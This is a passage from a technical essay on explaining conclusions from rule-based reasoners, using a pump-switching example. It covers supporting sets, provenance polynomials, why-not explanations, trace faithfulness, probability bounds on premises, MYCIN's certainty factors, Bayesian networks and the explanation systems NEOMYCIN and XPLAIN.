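A tree shows one way to reach a conclusion. An engineer who distrusts a particular sensor also needs to know whether the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the knowledge base gains two entries:

- **F5:** An operator reports abnormal noise from P-101.
- **R5:** Abnormal noise from a pump means bearing degradation.

The reasoner can now diagnose the bearing either from temperature and vibration or from noise.

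A supporting set is a set of facts and rules that together imply the conclusion, but would not if any one of them were missing. Another supporting set for the same conclusion may still have fewer entries. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues describe a supporting set as a proof reduced to a single step, from the starting statements directly to the conclusion.

Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, gives a simple algorithm for finding one. It starts with the whole knowledge base and takes the entries one at a time. If the conclusion still follows without an entry, the algorithm deletes it, and otherwise it keeps it. With 12 entries in the pump example, it needs 12 tests. Suppose it starts with F1:

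- Without F1, the conclusion still follows from the noise report, so F1 goes. F2 and R1 go for the same reason.
- F5 and R5 stay, because by then they provide the only remaining diagnosis.
- F3, F4, A1, R0, R2, R3 and R4 stay, because both ways of reaching the conclusion use them.

The algorithm returns a set of nine entries based on noise. If it had started with F5, it would have deleted F5 and R5 and returned ten entries based on temperature and vibration. Both answers are correct, and which one the engineer sees depends on the order of the tests.

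The algorithm requires monotonic logic, in which new entries never cancel old conclusions. The pump example meets this requirement only if the reasoner treats A1 as an ordinary statement. In a live system that checks for recorded faults itself, a new fault on P-102 would cancel the recommendation, and a set of entries that once supported it would no longer do so.

A program can find every supporting set with a search based on Raymond Reiter's hitting set tree. It finds one set, then deletes each of that set's entries in turn from the full knowledge base and looks for another set in what remains. This works because any other supporting set must lack at least one entry of the first. If it contained them all, its additional entries would be unnecessary, and it would not be a supporting set. In the pump example, the search might find the noise set first. Deleting F5 or R5 then leads to the temperature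 set, while deleting any of the other seven entries makes the conclusion impossible to derive. Once F5 is gone, deleting any entry of the temperature set also makes the conclusion impossible to derive, so there are only two supporting sets.

Larger knowledge bases can have far more supporting sets. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and either of two facts can establish each step. Those 40 facts produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, supporting sets. No algorithm can list them all quickly, because the length of the list grows exponentially with the number of steps. Few engineers would read it, since many of the sets differ by a single fact.

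In *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) propose showing a few explanations that differ as much as possible. They represent each explanation by the facts at the leaves of its tree and measure the distance between two explanations by counting the facts that appear in only one. For the pump, the explanations differ in F1, F2 and F5, so the distance is 3. Choosing the most diverse group is NP-hard, even with a single fixed rule. In their experiments, exact methods were practical only for groups of up to three explanations. An approximate method, which guarantees at least half the best possible diversity, usually took less than a second and came close to the best result. Three well-chosen explanations may be enough for an engineer, but a conclusion that appears to have three independent sources of evidence may still depend on one shared fact, and finding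 that fact requires a different representation.

### Provenance polynomials

The two pump sets have seven entries in common, so a list of both sets repeats them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced a notation that avoids this repetition. Each entry gets a variable. Multiplication means the reasoner uses entries together, and addition means either of two derivations is enough. The notation originally applied to database facts. Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023), in *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, extend it to the general statements of an ontology, and note that rules can also have variables if each rule gets its own extra fact as a condition.

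With lower-case letters for the variables, the expression for the pump recommendation builds up along the tree:

- P-101 has a degraded bearing: f1·f2·r1 + f5·r5
- P-101 may stop: (f1·f2·r1 + f5·r5)·r2
- E-4 may lose cooling: (f1·f2·r1 + f5·r5)·r2·f3·r3
- P-102 is available: a1·r0

R4 combines the last two with F4, so the polynomial for the recommendation is

(f1·f2·r1 + f5·r5)·r2·f3·r3·f4·a1·r0·r4.

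Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms, one for each derivation tree, and here the terms match the two supporting sets. Keeping the brackets saves space. For the conclusion with 20 steps, the expression would be a product of 20 brackets with two variables each, instead of a sum of about a million terms.

An engineer can use the polynomial to test what happens if an entry is unreliable. To ignore the temperature sensor, set f1 to 0 and every other variable to 1:

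(0·1·1 + 1·1)·1·1·1·1·1·1·1 = 1.

The conclusion still holds, because the noise report is enough for the diagnosis. Before F5 and R5 were added, the same test would have given 0. Setting a1 to 0 always gives 0, because a1 multiplies the whole expression, so evidence about P-101 cannot make up for missing information about P-102.

Setting f1 to 0 withdraws the reading but does not state that the bearing is cool. If a replacement sensor showed 60 °C, an engineer might suspect that something other than the bearing caused the noise. But no rule casts doubt on R5 when the bearing is cool, so the recommendation would stand.

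The polynomial also contains more information than a list of the facts involved. Green and colleagues give the example of two query results that both draw on records *r* and *s*, so a list of sources would be the same for both. The first result has the polynomial 2s² + rs, which means that two derivations use *s* twice and one uses *r* and *s* together. The second has 2r² + rs. If *r* is unreliable, the first result still follows from *s* alone, but the second has no derivation left.

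Other operations can replace ordinary multiplication and addition, provided they obey similar algebraic laws. Suppose each variable stands for the number of days since somebody last checked the entry. If multiplication becomes "take the larger" and addition becomes "take the smaller", each derivation gets the number of days since its least recently checked entry was checked, and the expression gives the smallest of these numbers. If nobody has inspected P-102 for two years and all the other entries were checked more recently, the result is 730 days, however recent the readings from P-101 are.

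Probabilities need a different calculation. If F1, F2 and F5 each have a probability of 0.95 and everything else is certain, putting these numbers into the polynomial gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.95 ≈ 1.85, which is impossible for a probability. The sum counts twice the cases in which both derivations hold. If the three facts are independent, the correct figure is 1 − (1 − 0.9025) × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.995.

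### "Why not" questions

Engineers may also want to know why a recommendation did not appear. Suppose the vibration of P-101 is only 5 mm/s and nobody has reported a noise, but a mechanic who stood next to the pump expected the software to recommend a switch. To explain why it didn't, the system has to check every rule that could have produced the recommendation and report which conditions failed, whereas a single successful derivation is enough to explain a recommendation that did appear.

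In this case, R4 failed because nothing indicated that E-4 might lose cooling. That conclusion requires a degraded bearing, which the reasoner can establish through either R1 or R5. R1 failed because 5 mm/s is below the 7 mm/s limit, and R5 failed because there was no noise report. An answer that mentioned only the vibration would be incomplete, because a noise report would also have been enough to establish a degraded bearing.

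Variables in the rules add to the work. R3 applies to any pump and any heat exchanger, so on a site with 40 pumps there are 40 ways to try to conclude that E-4 may lose cooling. At least 38 of them fail simply because the pump has nothing to do with E-4. A rule that linked two unnamed components, each of which could be any of 1,000, would have a million combinations to consider. Building the complete graph of successes and failures takes too much computation, so *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (2017) restricts the calculation to failures connected to the user's question.

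*First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) proves that, for rules without negation or loops, every failure goes back to facts missing from the input. For the mechanic, the missing facts are a high vibration reading and a noise report. The proof does not cover rules like R0, which can fail because a fact is present, such as a recorded fault on P-102.

MYCIN handled such questions by keeping a list, for each property, of the rules that could determine it. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found one relevant rule, which required a spherical organism. When asked why the organism was not spherical, MYCIN replied that the organism was definitely rod-shaped. Other answers took longer to reach. When a physician asked whether MYCIN had found out about a blood count, it replied that only Rule 109 would have used the count, to decide whether the organism was a contaminant. MYCIN had never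 needed to decide that. In response to a further question, it listed six rules that could have made the decision necessary, and the physician had to pick one to learn why that rule had failed.

Readers can check records of failure against the facts, just like records of success. The history tree that Scott and colleagues print shows Rule 009 failing at its first clause, which requires a gram-negative organism. But the organism in the dialogue was gram-negative, and the rule should have failed at its second clause, which requires a spherical shape. The printed entry is probably a mistake.

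More recent tools differ in how much they show. *PUG* (2018) lists all the failed derivations, which helps a developer who needs to see both the failed conditions and the missing facts. Soufflé has the user guide the search. *Why Not?* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2023) describes an add-on for the ontology editor Protégé that uses abduction and counterexamples. Abduction looks for statements, such as a noise report, that would make the missing conclusion follow if they were added. A counterexample is a possible situation in which everything in the ontology is true but the expected conclusion is false. Abduction is probably more helpful for the mechanic, because it points to something a person can check.

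### When a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful by construction if the reasoner records each step as it carries it out and names the rule it applied. MYCIN's history tree meets this standard for its medical rules, because the program translated into English the same rules that it executed. Its answers about why it had not tried a rule were less certain to be faithful, because the developers had written their own understanding of MYCIN's search procedure into the routines that produced those answers. If someone had changed the procedure without updating the routines, the explanations would have described the old version.

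Reasoners also rewrite rules to make them run faster. For example, an engine might merge R2 and R3 into the single rule that a heat exchanger may lose cooling if its pump has a degraded bearing. The conclusions stay the same, but the trace now contains a rule that no engineer wrote or approved and that has no rationale or review date. Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx (2026), in *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies*, study how to recover the original rules from such a trace. The simplest method is to run the original rules on the facts at the leaves of the trace, which takes polynomial time. This produces a correct proof that an engineer can compare with the approved rules, though the engine never carried it out in that form.

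Programs make similar changes when they prepare a trace for readers. In *The Shape of EL Proofs*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025) ran three sets of inference rules for the same family of ontology languages and translated the traces into statements that ontology engineers could inspect. They left out internal bookkeeping and, if a statement had several proofs, kept a smallest one. The three sets of rules still produced substantially different proofs, even for a simple conclusion. The layout of a proof therefore partly reflects the design of the reasoner, and its steps may not correspond to steps in the physical process.

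The deletion algorithm for supporting sets treats the reasoner as a black box. It checks only whether the conclusion still follows and does not use a trace. Peñaloza notes that Protégé's explanation service works this way, and that the approach needs no changes to the reasoner and benefits from every improvement in its speed. Methods that record the reasoner's own steps often have to switch off shortcuts, such as stopping at the first derivation, to find all the supporting sets. But a black-box method shows only that the conclusion follows from certain entries, which may not be the ones the reasoner used.

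This could easily mislead an investigation. Suppose that at 03:00 the software recommends the pump switch because of the temperature and vibration readings, and at 03:20 an operator reports the noise. The next morning, an investigator runs the deletion algorithm on the current knowledge base. The algorithm happens to test F1 first and returns the set based on noise. The conclusion follows from that set, but the noise report did not exist when the software made the recommendation. If the temperature sensor later proves faulty, the investigator might wrongly conclude that it had not affected the recommendation.

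An operator who has to decide now whether to switch pumps may need only a proof generated from the current facts, which may be shorter than the original trace. An investigator needs the original trace, stored with the readings and rule versions in use at the time. A developer looking for faults in the reasoner also needs that trace. If a separate program cannot prove a conclusion from the same entries, either the reasoner or that program is faulty. Even if the program can prove it, the reasoner may have reached it by a wrong step, which would show up only in the reasoner's own trace.

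## What a valid derivation establishes

Suppose an investigator has the original trace of the pump recommendation, and a second program confirms every step. Operators who follow the advice could still lose both pumps, because the second program does not check whether the entries in the knowledge base are true or whether the engineers left something out.

### Four separate properties

A good derivation needs four properties, and the pump recommendation could lack any one of them:

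- **The trace is faithful.** This fails if the reasoner diagnosed the bearing from temperature and vibration, but the operator's screen cites the noise report.
- **The steps are valid.** Say P-103 is the standby pump for a different heat exchanger. This property fails if a bug lets the reasoner apply R4 without matching the exchangers, so that it recommends switching from P-101 to P-103.
- **The premises are true.** This fails if the temperature sensor has drifted and the bearing is really at 70 °C, which makes F1 false.
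- **Nothing relevant is missing.** This fails if both pumps take oil from one contaminated tank and nobody has entered it.

Logicians call a derivation sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the distinction between validity and soundness to safety cases. Its software checks validity by examining only the argument's shape. Every branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption, and all branches must lead to one top claim. People must judge whether the argument is sound. The paper quotes the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that a proof can show at most that a program satisfies its specification, and that mathematics cannot establish whether the specification is useful.

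A derivation can be sound, with all ten entries behind the recommendation true, and still omit the oil tank. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with omissions by adding a "side-claim", for example that a team has identified all the hazards. They suggest that evidence of a well-accepted method, diligently applied, might be enough to support it. That seems generous, because HAZOP is a well-accepted method and one of the Ministry of Defence contractors who used it did not list excessive vibration.

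### Adams's bound

Engineers are rarely certain of a premise, so it helps to know how uncertain the conclusion can be as a result. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The logician Ernest Adams worked with this bound. Patrick Suppes had proved it in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

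The pump recommendation has ten premises: F1 to F4, A1, and R0 to R4.

| Probability of each premise | Minimum probability of the conclusion | Probability that all ten premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 90% | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |
| 95% | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |

The 50% is a worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. On 100 similar occasions, F1 would be wrong on five, F2 on another five, and so on through the list. Exactly one premise would then be false on each of 50 occasions, and the conclusion might be false on all 50. If the errors all fell on the same five occasions, the conclusion would hold on at least 95. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that the worst case requires extreme dependence between the premises. They also treat independence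 as an empirical assumption, which logic cannot supply. The premises about the pump may not be independent, because one faulty power supply could distort both the temperature and vibration readings.

The minimum falls quickly as a derivation gains premises. With 100 premises at 99% each, the minimum is zero, and the figure is 37% if the premises are independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both calculations to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each.

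A low minimum does not mean that the conclusion is probably false. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. The results always get lower towards the top of an argument and barely reflect its structure, even where several parts support the same claim in different ways.

The noise report, F5, and its rule, R5, give the pump diagnosis that kind of extra support. If each entry is 95% likely to be true, the minimum rises from 50% to 55%, because the derivation from noise uses only nine premises. The temperature and vibration readings don't raise this minimum further, since in the worst case they mislead whenever the noise does. If all twelve entries are independent, the chance that at least one derivation has only true premises is about 69%. Better evidence about P-101's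 bearing could raise that to at most 70%, because both derivations still depend on the other seven entries.

Adams and Levine give each premise a weight, which is highest when no other premise can take its place, and suggest taking the most care over the premises with the highest weights. A1 and R0 are among those premises here, so inspecting P-102 would be more useful than taking another reading from P-101.

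### The probability of a rule

A rule can be highly probable and still often be wrong when it applies. In standard logic, R1 is false only for a pump that is hot and vibrating but has a sound bearing. If 1% of pumps are hot and vibrating, and half of those have degraded bearings, R1 is false for only 0.5% of all pumps. It is then 99.5% probable for a pump chosen at random, but right only half the time for pumps that are hot and vibrating. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often a rule is right when it applies. Adams and Levine's analysis excludes conditional statements measured this way, so the figures in the table make sense only as estimates for this pump, given everything on record about it.

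R4 raises another difficulty because it ends in a recommendation, which can be read in two ways. It could mean that the site's procedure calls for a switch in this situation. An engineer can confirm that by reading the procedure, but the derivation then supports only the conclusion that the procedure calls for a switch, and switching may still be dangerous. R4 could also mean that switching is safe, which is false when the oil in both pumps is contaminated.

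Suppose R4 gave good advice on 99 of the last 100 occasions, and the pumps shared contaminated oil on the other one. The site's engineers might reasonably accept R4 as a general rule and enter it at 99%. But R4's advice is always bad when the pumps share contaminated oil. On such a night, P-102 starts up, its bearing begins to wear, and the operators keep E-4 at full load because they think they have solved the problem. Reducing the load and testing the oil first would have been safer. Adams's bound is still correct, but the 99% entered into it is an average over all occasions, and the operators needed a figure for this one.

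### Exceptions and missing records

An engineer has to enter the tank's contamination as a fact and also change R4 to recommend the switch *unless* both pumps share a contaminated supply. This exception makes R4 a default, a rule that applies unless there is a known exception.

To apply a default, the reasoner has to decide whether the exception holds. If it relies on the closed-world assumption, as R0 does, the amended R4 will still recommend the switch when nobody has tested the oil.

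An absent record can be good evidence, depending on who has looked. Bloomfield and Rushby measure the strength of evidence with a formula from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

The claim here is that P-102 is healthy, and the evidence is that no fault is on record. Suppose 10% of standby pumps have a fault, inspectors find and record 90% of faults, and they never report a fault in a healthy pump. A healthy pump then certainly has a clean record, while a faulty one has a clean record 10% of the time. The ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, and the chance of a fault falls from 10% to

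(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 1.1%.

If nobody inspects the pumps, faulty and healthy ones have equally clean records. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a clean record leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. R0 produces the same line in the trace whether or not anyone inspects the pumps. If R0 has a probability of only 90% and the other nine premises have 99% each, the recommendation's minimum probability drops from 90% to 81%.

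Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argues that default logic is better understood in terms of probability. The inspection example supports this view, since the calculation, unlike the default, separates an inspected pump from a neglected one. But the calculation needs a fault rate and a detection rate, which a site may not have. A simpler fix is to make R0 require an inspection within, say, the last 30 days. The reasoner would then stop concluding that a pump is available just because nobody had looked at it.

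### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's developers faced similar doubts about medical rules and attached a number to most of them. A certainty factor runs from −1 to 1. It expresses how much the evidence should change belief in a hypothesis, with negative numbers for evidence against it. MYCIN combined the factors as follows:

- If several conditions must all hold, take the lowest of their factors.
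- Along a chain of rules, multiply the factors.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the result is *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Suppose R1 has a factor of 0.8 and R5 has a factor of 0.5. If the readings and the noise report are certain, the combined support from R1 and R5 for bearing degradation is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. If R2 has a factor of 0.7, the support for "P-101 may stop" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

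A certainty factor of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a degraded bearing, because the probability also depends on how common degraded bearings are. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) shows that the rule for combining two positive factors follows from probability theory if a factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is how many times more likely the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A factor of 0.8 means λ = 5, and 0.5 means λ = 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their λ values multiply to 10, which gives a combined factor of 0.9. If one pump in 100 has a degraded bearing, this evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%. If half of all pumps have one, the same evidence gives a probability of 91%.

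In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams (1976; not the logician Ernest Adams) showed that the factors can also rank hypotheses wrongly. MYCIN originally defined a positive factor as the increase in a hypothesis's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, their factors are 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) found that this definition was also inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine the factors.

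Certainty factors also overcount evidence from a common source. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl. If all the reports came from one source, they should count for much less, but the certainty factor method combines them as though they were independent. The same would happen at the pump if the operator reported a noise only after seeing the vibration alarm.

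These faults did surprisingly little damage in MYCIN. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account from the MYCIN project, describes a test in which Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the factors in the rules to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When positive factors could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. Chains of rules were short, and one drug often treats several organisms. The pump software might be similarly robust if every bearing fault leads to the same advice, but less so if the right action depends on which fault is present.

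MYCIN's developers also acknowledge that many certainty factors mixed the strength of the evidence with the harm a mistake could cause. For instance, they gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. A physician who saw the number in an explanation could not tell how much of it reflected the evidence.

### Bayesian networks

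A Bayesian network keeps probabilities separate from costs and can represent common causes. It is a diagram of uncertain variables, with arrows usually running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the variables with arrows into it. Heckerman notes that experts find it easier to judge the chance of an effect given its cause, whereas rules with certainty factors usually require judgments from effect to cause. FMEA rows also link causes to effects, so an engineer could often draw the arrows directly from them.

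Put the oil into a small network, with an arrow to each pump's bearing. Suppose the oil is contaminated 2% of the time. Each bearing has a 50% chance of being degraded if the oil is contaminated and a 1% chance if it is clean. Before anyone looks at either pump, the chance that P-102's bearing is degraded is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2%.

Now a mechanic confirms that P-101's bearing is degraded. The chance that the oil is contaminated rises to 0.0100/0.0198 ≈ 50.5%, and the chance for P-102 becomes

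0.505 × 0.50 + 0.495 × 0.01 ≈ 26%.

The finding that triggered the recommendation to switch to P-102 is therefore also evidence that P-102 is damaged. R0 to R4 cannot express this. An explanation from the network could show that the damage to P-101 raised the chance of damage to P-102 from 2% to 26%, and that a reliable oil test would change that chance to either 1% or 50%. The operator would then know to test the oil before switching, if there is time.

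A network can also lower the probability of one cause when evidence for another appears. In Heckerman's example, a burglar alarm sounds and the radio then reports an earthquake, which could have set it off. The report makes an alarm more likely but a burglary less likely. A rule that always infers "burglary" from "alarm" gets this wrong. Similarly, if a mechanic found that P-101's bearing had been fitted badly, contaminated oil would become a less likely explanation for the damage, and P-102 would look safer.

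Larger networks need a way to select what to show. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) follows the routes from the evidence to the variable of interest and calculates the change in belief at each step. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) scores each argument by how strongly it favours a particular result, so that users see only the most relevant ones. Splitting a complex argument into simpler ones works well only if the product of their separate effects is close to their combined effect.

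In the pump network, how much each finding contributes depends on the order in which the findings are considered. If damage to P-101 is considered first and a positive oil test second, each adds about 24 percentage points to the probability of damage to P-102. If the oil test is considered first, it adds all 48 points and the damage to P-101 adds none. The final probability is 50% in both orders, so an explanation that gives each finding one fixed contribution leaves out how much the findings overlap.

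If the network had no variable for the oil and no arrow between the pumps, it would leave P-102 at 2% whatever happened to P-101. A missing arrow is a claim of independence that a reader could easily overlook.

### When displaying a premise helps

The strongest practical argument for derivations is that people can find, dispute and repair a wrong premise if they can see it. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) calls explanations of the reasoning process an invaluable tool for isolating and correcting inaccurate entries during system evaluation. Suppose P-101 has a new type of bearing that normally runs at 96 °C. A mechanic who sees the 90 °C limit in the trace can object to it, and an engineer can correct R1 for every later recommendation. If a model had learned this limit from its training data, the mechanic might notice that the advice was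 wrong but would have no entry to point to. The engineers would probably have to gather new examples, retrain the model and test it again. They could still measure how often the model was wrong, and a well-tested model may give better advice than an untested rule that people can read.

Correcting an entry can change a recommendation only if the system used that entry to produce it. Lacave and Díez describe "reconstructive" explanations, which may include arguments that played no part in the system's reasoning. A mechanic could disprove such an argument and still get the same recommendation.

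The wording of a premise also affects whether an operator questions it. An operator who reads "P-102 is available" has little reason to doubt it, but "no fault recorded, last inspected two years ago" points to something to check. The operator then needs the means and the time to check it. At 03:00, somebody can check the bearing with a handheld thermometer in a few minutes, but finding out whether the piping drawing is current may have to wait for the day shift. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice wrong premises even under good conditions.

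Readers cannot spot the missing oil tank by checking each displayed premise, because every premise may be true. Engineers can make some omissions visible by stating them as assumptions. They could add A2, "P-101 and P-102 share no supply that could disable both", and make R4 depend on it. Anyone who knows about the tank can then dispute A2. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends a similar practice for safety cases. For each recorded doubt, or "defeater", engineers would write down the assumptions behind it and the reasons for dismissing it, so that reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change.

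Some safety engineers also report how many of the recorded doubts they have resolved, one of the ways of expressing confidence that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. A team that had checked the sensor, the drawing and P-102's inspection date could report three out of three even if the pumps shared a tank, as long as nobody had raised that question.

Adding A2 improves the pump derivation but lowers the conclusion's minimum probability under Adams's bound. With each premise at 95%, the minimum falls from 50% for ten premises to 45% for eleven. The doubt about shared supplies already existed, but the sum for ten premises left it out.

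## Turning a derivation into an explanation people can use

MYCIN could display its rules but not justify them. William Clancey found this while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and describes it in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). Under one rule, physicians should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule contains none of the reasoning behind it, so a student who asked MYCIN to justify it could only get the rule again. The missing reasoning is that the drug settles in growing bone and blackens the child's permanent teeth, and that people mind having black teeth.

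MYCIN could give good advice without the reason behind its rule against tetracycline for children under eight, because the steps linking the child's age to that advice are the same for nearly every patient. A physician needs the reason to handle exceptions, since the rule alone doesn't show whether the drug would discolour the teeth or stop the heart. Clancey points out that someone who knows the harm is stained teeth can deliberately break the rule to treat an infection that may kill the child.

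### Trace, rationale and strategy

Clancey's criticism separates three kinds of explanation:

- A trace lists the facts and rules that the system used. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both produce traces.
- A rationale gives the reason why a rule is right, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.
- A strategy explanation gives the reason why the system pursued one line of inquiry before another.

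MYCIN contained some strategy, but in a form it could not explain. Rule 543 links steroid treatment to certain bacteria. Its first condition is that the patient has meningitis, and its third is that the infection is bacterial. The rule's author had put the general question before the specific one, as a physician would, but MYCIN stored the order without the reason. Sometimes the order had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

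Rationales are hard to collect. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A rationale also has no natural end, because each step can be explained in more detail. The explanation for tetracycline, for example, soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suggests stopping at an idea the reader already knows, such as harm to the body.

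But a false rationale can also satisfy a reader. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that explanation, although the rule is sound and the phrase still helps people remember it. In a safety-critical system, a false rationale could lead an engineer to break a rule at the wrong time, so somebody should check and approve the rationale as carefully as the rule.

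### How NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN stored what MYCIN left out

Clancey and others rebuilt MYCIN's rules as NEOMYCIN, which keeps diagnostic strategy separate from medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for choosing the next step, all written without reference to medicine.

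In a sample NEOMYCIN consultation, the user types WHY when asked whether a patient called Mary has a fever. The program's explanation is that the question helps determine whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, the user is asked whether a biopsy has ever found granulomas, small clusters of immune cells. This question tests for tuberculosis, and the explanation is only that granulomas make tuberculosis more likely. Both explanations come from the same task, but a different metarule applied the second time because granulomas are weaker evidence. NEOMYCIN records each task and each successful metarule as it runs, so its explanations reflect what it did.

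That was true only of steps the developers had written as tasks. Some control remained in ordinary program functions, which NEOMYCIN could not explain adequately, and the developers later converted two of them. The rebuilding also took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors, who had to work out why they had arranged the conditions that way. Trials suggested that users need to understand the medical concepts before strategy explanations help them much.

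In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) worked on the missing rationales. An earlier program gave physicians advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its toxic one, and produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, the explanation was that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, added myxedema to one list and removed it from another. This was faithful to the code, but a physician had to work out that the program was lowering the dose.

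XPLAIN writes the advisory program itself and keeps a record of why it wrote each part:

1. Developers enter a model of causes. Digitalis, low potassium and high calcium each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation.
2. They also enter general principles. One covers any finding that can combine with a drug to cause a dangerous change. If the patient has such a finding, the program should reduce the dose.
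3. XPLAIN searches the model for findings that fit the principle. It finds two, low potassium and high calcium, writes a check for each, and saves the part of the model that matched.

When a physician asks why a program generated by XPLAIN asks for a potassium level, the program gives the chain of causes and explains that it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN generates the code and the explanations from the same model, so the explanations stay consistent with the code. However, if nobody had entered the effect of calcium into the model, the program would never ask for a calcium level, and its remaining explanations would look just as complete.

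Before building XPLAIN, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the older program and ask questions aloud. They asked how the program did things and why, but also what its questions meant. One asked whether "stable" kidney function could mean abnormal but steady. XPLAIN does not address questions about meaning.

### Three explanations of the pump recommendation

For the switch from P-101 to P-102, the three kinds might read as follows:

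- **Trace:** The bearing of P-101 is at 96 °C and the pump vibrates at 9.2 mm/s, so the bearing is degraded (R1). P-101 may therefore stop (R2), and E-4, which it cools, may lose cooling (R3). P-102 is the standby pump for E-4 and has no recorded fault, so it is available (R0). Switch to P-102 (R4).
- **Rationale:** A worn bearing has more friction, which heats it, and lets the shaft move, which increases vibration. If the bearing seizes, water stops flowing through E-4. Switching to a standby pump helps because it is unlikely to fail at the same time for the same reason.
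- **Strategy:** A high temperature reading can come from a hot bearing or a faulty sensor. The software consults a second instrument before it sends anyone to the pump, so it asked for the vibration reading next.

The software can generate the trace from the derivation tree, but engineers have to supply the rationale by writing down a reason for each rule. Explaining the strategy requires a further rule about the order of checks, which R0 to R4 do not include. A reasoner that only chains forward has no line of inquiry to explain, because it applies every rule it can.

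Readers can dispute something different in each explanation. A mechanic might question the temperature limit behind the trace. Anyone who knows that the pumps share an oil tank can see that the last sentence of the rationale may be false here, even though nobody has entered the tank into the system. An electrician who knows that both sensors share a power supply could object that the second instrument is not independent. A language model could make all three explanations read more smoothly, but might make them less faithful. An experiment with auditors, described under trust and reliance, compared the effects of the three kinds of explanation.

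### Measuring and shortening a derivation

The pump trace fits in a paragraph, but derivations from large knowledge bases can be much longer. Alrabbaa and colleagues, in their comparison of three sets of inference rules, used several measures of how demanding a proof is to read. Applied to the pump tree, and counting its statements but not the rules beside them, they give:

| Measure | Why it matters to a reader | Pump tree |
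|---|---|---|
| Size: the number of statements | Time needed to read everything | 10 |
| Depth: the longest path from a fact to the conclusion | Time needed to follow one suspicious branch | 4 steps |
| Bushiness: size divided by depth plus one | How far the proof is from a single chain | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| Cutwidth: the most statements to keep in mind at once, in the best reading order | Memory | 3 |

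The order of the steps affects how much a reader must remember at once. A reader who starts with all five recorded facts has to keep five things in mind. A reader who instead works up from the two sensor readings to "E-4 may lose cooling", then from A1 to "P-102 is available", and adds F4 last never has to hold more than three. Another measure, step complexity, estimates how hard each inference is to follow.

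A program can search for a smaller proof of the same conclusion. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) shows that this search is much easier for proofs written as trees, which repeat a statement each time they use it, than for proofs in general.

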